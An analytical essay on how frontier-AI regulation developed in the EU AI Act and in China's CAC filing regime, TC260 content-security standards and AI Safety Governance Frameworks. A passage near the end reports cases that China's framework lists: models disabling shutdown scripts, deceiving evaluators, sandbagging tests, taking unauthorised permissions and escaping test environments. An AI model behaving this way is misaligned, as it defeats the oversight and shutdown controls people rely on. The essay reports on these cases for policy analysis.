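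In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to the Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, short descriptions of their models. Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first. The three governments wrote that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", as quoted by TechInformed. This was close to the Commission's reasoning in 2021 and to what Microsoft had told the Commission in March.

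Eighteen months earlier, before Mistral existed, the French presidency had drafted the first duties on suppliers of general-purpose AI. The timing suggests that having a promising domestic developer made the French government less willing to regulate, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes the change in all three governments to pressure from domestic AI companies. But a presidency drafts compromises for all the member states, so the 2022 text may not have reflected France's own preference.

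Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and this became the basis for the final talks. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a version from the last days of the talks, also exempted models with openly published parameters from most obligations. This exemption was valuable to Mistral and Meta, which both published such models. The Spanish presidency told the other governments that rules for models would need more central enforcement than rules for products, through a new AI Office (Council of the EU). The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after a session that lasted 36 hours according to Gstrein and colleagues. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed in May.

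### The two tiers in the final act

The act drops the term "foundation model" and regulates general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models of "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model usually qualifies if it generates text, speech, images or video and was trained with more than 10^23 operations, just under the amount used for GPT-3.

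Every supplier of such a model must document it, give customers the information they need to build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A supplier that releases the model under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the summary. The recruitment agency can therefore demand information about the model inside its CV screener, which it could not do under the 2021 draft. But if GPT-3 marks down applicants from one ethnic group, these basic duties do not oblige OpenAI to correct it, even though they grew out of the argument that only the developer can repair a shared fault at its source.

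The second tier covers models with systemic risk. The act defines this risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators cannot easily measure such capabilities before a model is finished, so Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 operations in total to train it.

By a common approximation, training a standard language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. A model of the same size would need about 9.5 trillion tokens to reach the Act's threshold of 10^25. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and over 15 trillion tokens, used nearly 4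 × 10^25 operations. Meta published the model's parameters, but open release does not exempt a model from the systemic-risk duties.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception to the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. When deciding, it considers benchmark results, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and the model's reach, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In the EU, unlike in California, the amount of computation creates only a starting assumption. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of Parliament.

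The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

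The Act's definition of systemic risk covers a wider range of harms than California's. It includes large-scale damage to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Recital 110 mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and models that copy themselves, but also discrimination and disinformation. Legislators thus combined the usual list of frontier dangers with the concerns about rights they had focused on since 2021.

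### Did ChatGPT or the developers cause the change?

The EU began working on rules for suppliers of general-purpose AI before ChatGPT launched, so the launch cannot be why it started. Lawyers had described the gap sixteen months before the launch, the French presidency had drafted duties six months before, and all the governments' ambassadors had agreed a version twelve days before. Uuk makes a similar argument, and the Future of Life Institute has an interest in showing that its warnings came early, but the Council's documents confirm the most important dates.

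ChatGPT probably explains why the rules became specific. The Council had left the content of the rules to a later Commission decision and allowed suppliers to avoid them with a disclaimer. In February 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory described Parliament as postponing the question too, but four months later Parliament had written duties into the law itself. Without ChatGPT, the act would probably have had only a few sentences on general-purpose AI, and people would have argued for years about how to apply them.

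The early record does not fit well with the claim that developers brought the frontier-model framing to the EU. In 2022 OpenAI, Microsoft and Google wanted to keep the heaviest duties on the companies that applied their models. OpenAI first met the Commission after the French text had appeared. The US government also lobbied for weaker rules. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it suggested in August 2023 that the experts checking foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

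The top tier of autumn 2023, however, came three months after *Frontier AI Regulation*, which staff of the same companies had helped to write. Microsoft supported a focus on the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that talk of existential risk helped large companies gain political access and distracted from present harms. This would explain Microsoft's position better than Google's, since Google wanted the tier removed.

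It is at least as plausible that the ideas behind the systemic-risk provisions came through campaigners and researchers. According to his biography, Uuk contributed to those provisions, but this does not establish how much of the text came from the institute. Recital 110 attributes its list of dangers to "international approaches", which is an unusually open acknowledgement of borrowing. The threshold has the same form as the one in Biden's executive order, issued less than six weeks before the December deal, but is ten times lower. Negotiators were considering a top tier by mid-October, before both that order and the Bletchley summit, so neither can have started the discussion.

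Europeans had raised concerns about uncontrollable AI before 2023, without success. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the Commission's 2018 expert group, proposed a red line against AI that people can no longer understand and control. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that nobody took this seriously. In 2023 the negotiators seem to have taken from abroad a legal form for these concerns and the confidence that other governments shared them. The duties on ordinary general-purpose models, by contrast, have a well-documented European origin in the problem of divided responsibility.

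### The Code of Practice and the 2026 omnibus

The act states the systemic-risk duties in a few lines and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the act until formal standards exist. The AI Office organised the drafting, which involved nearly a thousand participants, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and requires developers to write down in advance how they will assess and limit those risks.

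That chapter lists four risks that developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. But the four listed risks are much closer to the concerns of American frontier policy than the act's broad definition is, so the European rules moved further towards the frontier framing after legislators had finished the act.

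Lobbying continued while the code was being drafted. Early in 2025 Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports that the campaign group and its German partner LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process". More than twenty companies signed the finished code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers catastrophic risk, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

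The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand information, test models, order changes and take a model off the market. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Uuk counted more than 125 staff at the AI Office in July 2026, along with a scientific panel of 60 experts who are not allowed to have ties to AI suppliers.

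In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the act through the digital omnibus on AI. The amendments would postpone the rules for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. They would not similarly delay the rules for general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) argued that the wider digital package repeated the main demands of large technology companies. The delay in the standards was reason enough for some postponement, whatever the companies wanted, but under the proposal the model rules, which were added to the act late, would be enforceable well before much of its original core.

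The Commission also wanted the omnibus to give the AI Office more power over products made by the same company as the underlying model. If OpenAI sold its own CV screener, the AI Office could supervise both the screener and the model inside it. A national authority would remain responsible for the recruitment agency's screener, even if the agency had built it on the same model. In April 2026 the presidency was still asking governments for flexibility on points including the division of work between the office and national authorities (Council of the EU, 2026).

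## China's algorithm filing and content-security tests

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, China brought three sets of binding AI rules into force. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, led the work on all three and has since added rules on labelling and AI companions. The CAC dates from 2014, and its central task has always been to control online content. Its AI rules therefore apply mostly to services that the public can use, and none contains a compute threshold.

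### Five sets of rules, 2022 to 2026

| Rules | In force | Trigger | Regulated party | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | An online service selects or ranks content by algorithm | The service provider | Promote approved content and let users switch recommendations off |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | An online service generates or edits text, images, sound or video | The service provider and the supplier of its technology | Review prompts and outputs, and mark synthetic content |
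| Generative AI (interim measures) | August 2023 | A company offers generated content to the public in mainland China | The service provider | Keep prohibited content out of training data and outputs |
| Labelling | September 2025 | A service generates synthetic content or a platform spreads it | The service provider and the platform | Add visible labels and hidden metadata |
| AI companions | July 2026 | A service imitates a person and offers continuous emotional interaction | The service provider | Prevent dependence, protect minors and assess safety |

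Under the rules on recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI, a provider must also assess its service's security and file its algorithm with the CAC if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". The phrase refers to a political effect, that people might form opinions through the service or use it to organise. The rules set no user threshold or technical test for it. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the fullest account of how officials apply it, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers that the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise conducted for the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2024. The lawyers' experience suggests that it covers all the usual chatbots and image generators open to the public, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses. It clearly covers a weak chatbot with a large audience but not a powerful model that never leaves the laboratory.

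The recommendation rules apply to news feeds, search engines, shopping sites and delivery apps. Providers must "actively transmit positive energy" and adjust lists of popular topics by hand to match "mainstream value orientations". Users can delete the tags an app has attached to them and demand an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their rights. Companies may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their characteristics. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) points out that the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the rules.

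"Deep synthesis" is an older Chinese term for roughly the same technology as generative AI. The CAC and two ministries signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The rules covered generated text. All synthetic content must carry a digital watermark, with a conspicuous label if it could mislead the public. Providers of software that edits faces or voices must remind users to get consent from the person being edited. Suppliers of the underlying technology must also assess its security and file their algorithms. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once as a service provider for its consumer app and once as a technical supporter for the products it sells to businesses. China gave technology suppliers these duties some nineteen months before the EU's act entered into force.

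The interim measures on generative AI followed in July 2023. They require a chatbot's output to reflect "core socialist values". They do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires providers to follow the filing procedure in the recommendation rules.

The 2025 labelling rules extended the watermarking duty from the companies that generate content to the platforms that spread it. A generated video needs a label that viewers can see and a hidden one in the file's metadata. When someone uploads the video elsewhere, the platform must check for the hidden label and warn its users.

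On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued the rules for AI companions. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the final text by the law firm City-Yuwa, they cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to offer continuous emotional interaction. The rules exclude customer service, study aids and work assistants. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they must remind users to watch the time after two hours of continuous use. If a user is clearly at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

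Of the five sets of rules, only these have thresholds based on the number of users. California and the EU base theirs on the computation used to train a model. A provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office when it launches a companion or adds companion features, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Small services are not exempt, since every launch requires an assessment, but the thresholds make the provider assess the service again once many people depend on it. The assessment must cover the users' ages, how long they spend on the service and how the provider handles emergencies.

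Fines under the companion rules are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (under $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed, although other laws may allow larger fines. The more serious penalty is an order to stop the service. App stores must also check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing, and must reject or remove apps that break the rules.

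The December 2025 draft was stricter on industry. Concordia AI (2026), in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, reports that it covered all human-like AI and required a human to take over the conversation in emergencies such as suicidal thoughts. The final text narrowed the scope and replaced the takeover requirement with the weaker duty to intervene, but strengthened protections for children. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for not clearly defining the regulated party, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. European lawyers raised much the same problem about GPT-3 in 2021.

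### News feeds, face swaps and delivery riders

The history of the early rules helps explain why they cover both socialist values and delivery workers' rest breaks. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, traced the provisions on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis through state media, committee papers and conversations with people who advised on the drafts. He found that the Communist Party's concern about online content started the process, and that scholars, journalists and companies then influenced the final rules.

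The concern over recommendation algorithms began with Toutiao, an app that by 2016 had become China's most popular source of news. Its algorithm gave each reader more of what that reader liked. Previously the party could hold a person responsible for putting a story on the front page, but no editor chose the stories Toutiao showed. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of its parent company ByteDance, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. Within weeks the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. Criticism in the state press grew through 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

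Deepfakes became an issue in February 2019, when an internet user put one actress's face on another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip spread widely, and within months legislators had adopted a ban on such misuse of a person's likeness. A popular face-swapping app, Zao, caused another outcry that August, and the CAC hastily issued a rule on audio and video in November.

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games and film business, had commercial reasons to fear a broad crackdown. In May 2020 its research institute published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unscientific name that stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. That term had never appeared in Chinese state media before. In January 2022 the CAC used it in the title of its draft. Sheehan found no direct evidence of why the CAC chose it. Tencent may have lobbied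 for the term, or officials may have adopted it without lobbying. Tencent's success was mixed, because its report had described many applications besides face swaps to show how useful the technology was, and the CAC's final definition covered these too.

The evidence is stronger for the workers' clause. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, which together held 98% of the food-delivery market, set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights and sometimes died. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused public outrage. Advisers who worked on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that the article was the reason for the clause. The police continued to detain riders who organised strikes.

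Foreign ideas were part of the discussion throughout. Almost every early article on deepfakes in the Chinese state press cited American research. The CAC's staff have limited technical and legal knowledge of AI, so it often consults widely, and more than a hundred experts may advise on a single regulation. One expert consulted on the recommendation rules pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by its agencies. But the model for China's algorithm registry may equally have been domestic, since Liu Deliang, a Chinese law professor, had called for a registry of company algorithms as early as 2016.

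This history bears on whether countries develop frontier rules on their own or import them. Chinese officials borrowed freely from the United States well before the Bletchley summit, but they took what helped with problems they already had at home, such as who controls the news, whose face appears in a video and how hard app companies can push their workers. In Sheehan's account of the years up to 2022, nobody proposes a special regime for the most capable models. The American debate that Chinese experts were following had not yet produced one to copy, so the lack of Chinese proposals shows only that these domestic concerns did not lead to the frontier framing by themselves.

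### Algorithm filing and generative AI filing

Two procedures have grown out of the duty to file. One is algorithm filing, which dates from the 2022 recommendation rules. Within ten working days of starting a service, the provider enters its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment in an online system. China has long kept such records for building projects, books and websites, and a filing is normally not a licence. Lawyers told Bit Wise that algorithm filing is fairly easy and largely a formality.

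The public sees only a small part of each filing. When the CAC published the first batch in August 2022, each entry contained a short, non-technical description. According to Meituan's entry, its algorithm makes four estimates of a delivery time and uses the longest. Screenshots in the CAC's user manual show that it also asks which datasets a company used for training, whether the company built them or found them publicly, and whether they include biometric or identity data. The CAC keeps these answers private to protect trade secrets. New York's directory has similar entries but covers the city's own algorithms rather than those of companies, so citizens can use it to monitor their government.

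The text of the law provides no separate basis for generative AI filing. Article 17 mentions only security assessments and algorithm filing, but during 2023 the CAC began to put public chatbots through a second, much harder review before launch. "Practice started first," one lawyer told Bit Wise, "and then formal law-making may follow later." The company gives test accounts to provincial officials, who question the model, though by some accounts outside agencies working for the CAC do this instead. If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. No company formally fails, but one can go a long time without passing. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise disagreed on several details, including whether provincial offices run tests themselves or just forward the documents to Beijing.

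For this review the company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for data labelers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The public again sees little of this. The CAC publishes the names of services that have completed the filing but not of those still waiting. A live app must display its model's name and the filing number in a prominent place or on its product page.

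A company that builds an app on another company's filed model only has to register with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and does not go through the national filing. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. The additions in September and October included three services that run on mobile phones and one AI companion. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations more than doubled in ten months, while filings grew by two-thirds.

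Other rules have begun to rely on these procedures. Under ethics-review measures that China adopted in 2026, certain high-risk AI projects need a second review by experts. The law firm Han Kun (2026) notes that companies can skip this second review if they have already completed a filing that included an ethics review.

### A new chatbot goes through the tests

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, sets the technical requirements. In February 2024 it released TC260-003, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, which must pass the tests, helped draft the 2025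 standard alongside universities, state laboratories and a research institute of the police ministry. European manufacturers similarly help write product standards.

Both documents use the same list of 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and spreading pornography or false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The other two, serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for sensitive services such as medical advice. The Chinese word *anquan* in the titles can mean "safety" or "security", and the tests mostly examine content security, which means keeping prohibited material out of the data and the answers.

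A Hangzhou start-up that has trained its own model and wants to offer the public a chatbot would have to meet these main numerical requirements.

| Item | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, manual check | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, software check | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
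| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | Weekly updates |
| Main question bank | 2,000 questions | Monthly updates |
| Answers, manual check | 1,000 questions from the bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, software check | 1,000 questions from the bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

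The figures in TC260-003 and the 2025 standard are almost the same. The 2025 standard applies the two checks of training data separately to text, images, audio and video. TC260-003 required two software checks of the answers, one with keywords and one with a classification model (a program that sorts text into categories), each on 1,000 questions. The 2025 standard combines these two checks.

The start-up first checks its data sources, which may be web domains, commercial suppliers or public datasets. If more than 5% of a sample from a source is illegal or unhealthy, the start-up must leave out the whole source. Foreign data must be in reasonable proportion to domestic data. TC260-003 also prohibited training on information that China blocks under its internet laws. The start-up then filters the data it has collected, and its staff read a sample of 4,000 items, of which no more than 160 can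 be bad.

Next the start-up compiles the keywords. At least 200 must relate to each of the eight risks to socialist values and at least 100 to each kind of discrimination. These minimums account for only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords, so the start-up decides what most of the list contains. After launch, it must screen what users type, and it uses the list again for this. Under TC260-003, providers were to take measures such as suspending users who entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers choose how many violations trigger such measures.

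The question bank must cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each risk to socialist values and each kind of discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the others. The start-up puts 1,000 of the questions to its model and can pass only if human reviewers find no more than 100 of the answers unacceptable. The reviewers judge each answer before any other software has altered it, so the start-up cannot pass by adding a word filter.

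The refusal tests also prevent a start-up from passing with a chatbot that avoids all political questions. Such a chatbot would do well on the questions it should refuse, but it would fail the set it should answer, where it may decline at most 15 out of 300. That set includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The start-up has to teach the model acceptable answers to these questions, which is harder than teaching it to refuse.

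All these rates are averages, so a model can pass while failing every question on one topic. If the start-up builds the smallest permitted banks, a random sample of 1,000 questions will contain about 25 on inciting subversion. The model could get all of them wrong and still score 97.5%, provided its other answers were acceptable. In the refusal test, about 12 of the 300 questions would concern subversion. A model that answered all 12 but refused the rest would score 96% and also pass. The CAC's own testers would almost certainly catch such a model, because everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to be their priority. The published figures are probably best read as the preparation a company needs before the CAC's own tests.

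TC260-003 required the pass rates but only recommended sizes for the keyword list and question banks. The 2025 standard puts the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers in its main text, and the other figures in an appendix marked "for reference". The "T" in GB/T means the entire standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but a start-up that needs the CAC's acceptance has a strong reason to follow it.

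Under TC260-003, the start-up can test itself or hire an outside assessor. It judges its compliance with each provision, explains any failure and says how it plans to correct the problem. An in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. Each signatory can expect questions if the chatbot causes a scandal. The company must reassess the model after an important update.

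The 2025 standard is more detailed on personal data and copyright. For example, in a random sample of 4,000 items of training data, none may contain personal information without the person's consent or another legal ground. In its introduction, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly. The consent rule looks nearly impossible to meet in full for data scraped from the internet on a large scale.

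### How close this comes to frontier licensing

Bit Wise's title compares the filing with SB 1047, a California bill that the state's governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

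Specialists disagree about whether the Chinese filing amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only have to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan thinks regulators have turned registration into something more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view for companies that offer a new model to the public. Zhang's description fits apps that use a model already filed and need only local registration, so she and Sheehan may partly be describing different companies.

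Chinese officials test a new public chatbot before its release and can keep it off the market. Frontier regulation in the West mostly lacks such a step. SB 1047 would have left the testing to developers and private auditors, and neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act makes a release depend on official approval.

The Chinese tests, however, measure how often a model gives an unacceptable answer to a prepared question, whereas frontier evaluations are meant to find the most dangerous thing a model can do. A 90% pass rate is a sensible target for a service that produces millions of ordinary answers, some of which will embarrass the company or the government. It would be useless as protection against a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, since a user refused nine times could succeed on the tenth. TC260-003 included a sentence urging caution about AI that might deceive people, copy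 itself or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for this. Chinese officials have dealt with loss of control mainly in other documents.

The two approaches also cover different models. Only a few dozen models worldwide were above the EU's threshold by mid-2025, while the CAC has accepted 1,245 services, so most of the services it reviews must be far from the frontier. A company doesn't have to file a model that it keeps for internal use. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, and about 45% of them had completed the filing. Some of the others were probably waiting, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutes that may never have planned a public service.

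Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch a product abroad while they wait for the CAC. Allowing this is reasonable if the aim is to control what people in China read, but less so if the aim is to prevent cyberattacks or an engineered epidemic, because a release in Singapore or Brazil would be just as dangerous as one in Beijing.

China's pre-release review of models also arose separately from the frontier debate, as an extension of its control of online content. The CAC's draft of the generative AI measures, published in April 2023, already required a security assessment before launch, using a procedure that dated from 2018. *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared three months later. This supports part of the "natural" hypothesis, since a government can decide independently that it needs to examine models as well as their uses, but it does not show that the government will then concentrate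 on the strongest models.

The filing and testing system could still be used for frontier-model policy later. Companies are used to handing over test accounts and rerunning tests after updates, and TC260 could fairly easily add questions about weapons or hacking to the question bank. Changing what triggers a filing would be harder, but without that change a dangerous model in private use would remain outside the system, however good the questions were.

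The CAC may have a practical reason to reconsider which models it examines closely. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling with the number of applications and was thinking of reserving the full review for high-risk models. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to simplify the filing of large models and improve standards for classifying and grading them. A grading system could rank models by capability, which would give China a frontier tier. So far the CAC has instead distinguished companies that have their own model from those that use another company's, and companion chatbots from other chatbots.

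## How frontier risk entered Chinese policy without a frontier-model law

China's official warnings about loss of control and weapons appear chiefly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The warnings have become more concrete with each version, but companies face no penalty for ignoring them. In October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls, the closest China has come to a binding duty based on what a model can do.

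### From a distant possibility to reported cases

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The framework covered risks including the spread of weapons knowledge and AI beyond human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Its discussion of loss of control was speculative. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the drafters could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

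Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and described a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power. TC260 added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which a later expert commentary on the CAC's website described as a guard against risks to human survival and development. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that TC260 also expanded its treatment of catastrophic risk and the misuse of open-source models.

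The second version of the framework introduced five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists three criteria for grading: where people apply the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Only the level of intelligence resembles the kind of criterion that triggers a frontier-model law. A fairly weak system that makes decisions in many hospitals could therefore receive a higher grade than a much stronger model in a laboratory. TC260 has begun work on a national grading standard, but the standard's title refers to AI applications, not models.

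TC260 published the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. The drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, they write that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and they ask whether people will be able to foresee and control the speed and direction of this development.

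The document now lists unexpected behaviour among the defects of models themselves, alongside hallucination (the invention of false information). To complete a task, a model may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box describes cases the industry has reported. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after being told to shut down. Others recognised a test and deliberately did worse. The box also mentions models that escaped a test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores, a description that closely matches the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face.

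TC260 treats cyberattack similarly, warning that an agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence, might attack a network without being told to while pursuing a legitimate goal. The framework also compares open and closed models. Outsiders have difficulty auditing a closed model's safeguards. With an open model, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The risks of open models are awkward for China because its companies publish many of their best models.

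Official statements on weapons have been less consistent. A Chinese white paper on arms control warned about combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but *AI Safety in China #24* points out that it ignored other weapons of mass destruction and cyber misuse. By September 2026 the CAC was highlighting biological risks as well as loss of control, according to the headline of a brief in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026).

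The same framework also covers biased algorithms, badly labelled data and personal information that leaks from models. It lists foreign export controls as well, because they can cut off the supply of chips. TC260 has added frontier dangers to a general list of AI risks, without separating the companies that might cause those dangers from everyone else.

### Scientists, companies and a network of institutes

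Chinese scientists discussed these dangers with foreign colleagues before the first framework appeared. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior researchers, produced a statement in Beijing on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. The signatories included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and the Canadian researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The red lines covered systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help people build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive their developers.

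Six months later, TC260 included self-copying and power-seeking in version 1.0. The overlap suggests that TC260's drafters knew this debate, but they did not simply copy the Beijing list, since version 1.0 also mentions self-awareness and the list does not. The debate was not entirely foreign, because Chinese scientists helped write the statement.

Frontier risk also entered Chinese policy through company commitments. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, set up safety teams, be more open about what their models can do and study frontier risks. These promises are voluntary, like the similar ones Western developers had already made.

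Their effect on the companies seems modest. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) is an Asia Society report on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference held in Shanghai in July 2026. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance issue and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave the laboratories with less computing power for safety tests, though this argument also suits companies that want more chips.

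Chinese AI companies show some signs of change. That autumn, Concordia AI reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi, and a new safety department at ByteDance. In an article published by Tsinghua CISS, its deputy director, Xiao Qian, describes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's Tang Jie as publicly stressing safety evaluation and responsible deployment in preparation for artificial general intelligence.

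The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Britain and the United States had each set up a government institute to evaluate advanced models, and foreign observers kept asking where the Chinese one was. Foreign governments had created some of the demand for a Chinese counterpart. Paul Triolo, writing in the same Asia Society report as Graylin, describes the association as a network of existing organisations. He thinks this structure is deliberate, because Beijing also spreads responsibility among overlapping bodies in semiconductors and biotechnology.

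The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most technically capable member of this wider community. It trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares models on hundreds of benchmarks. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk-management framework for frontier models. Much like Western companies' safety policies, it sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for dangers that developers must not allow.

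A model's capability matters here, but only within a voluntary scheme. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also develops models that compete with those it might assess. Concordia AI, which runs its own monitoring platform, reported in August 2026 that several models had crossed a key threshold and that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Those results can embarrass a developer, but they do not trigger a legal duty.

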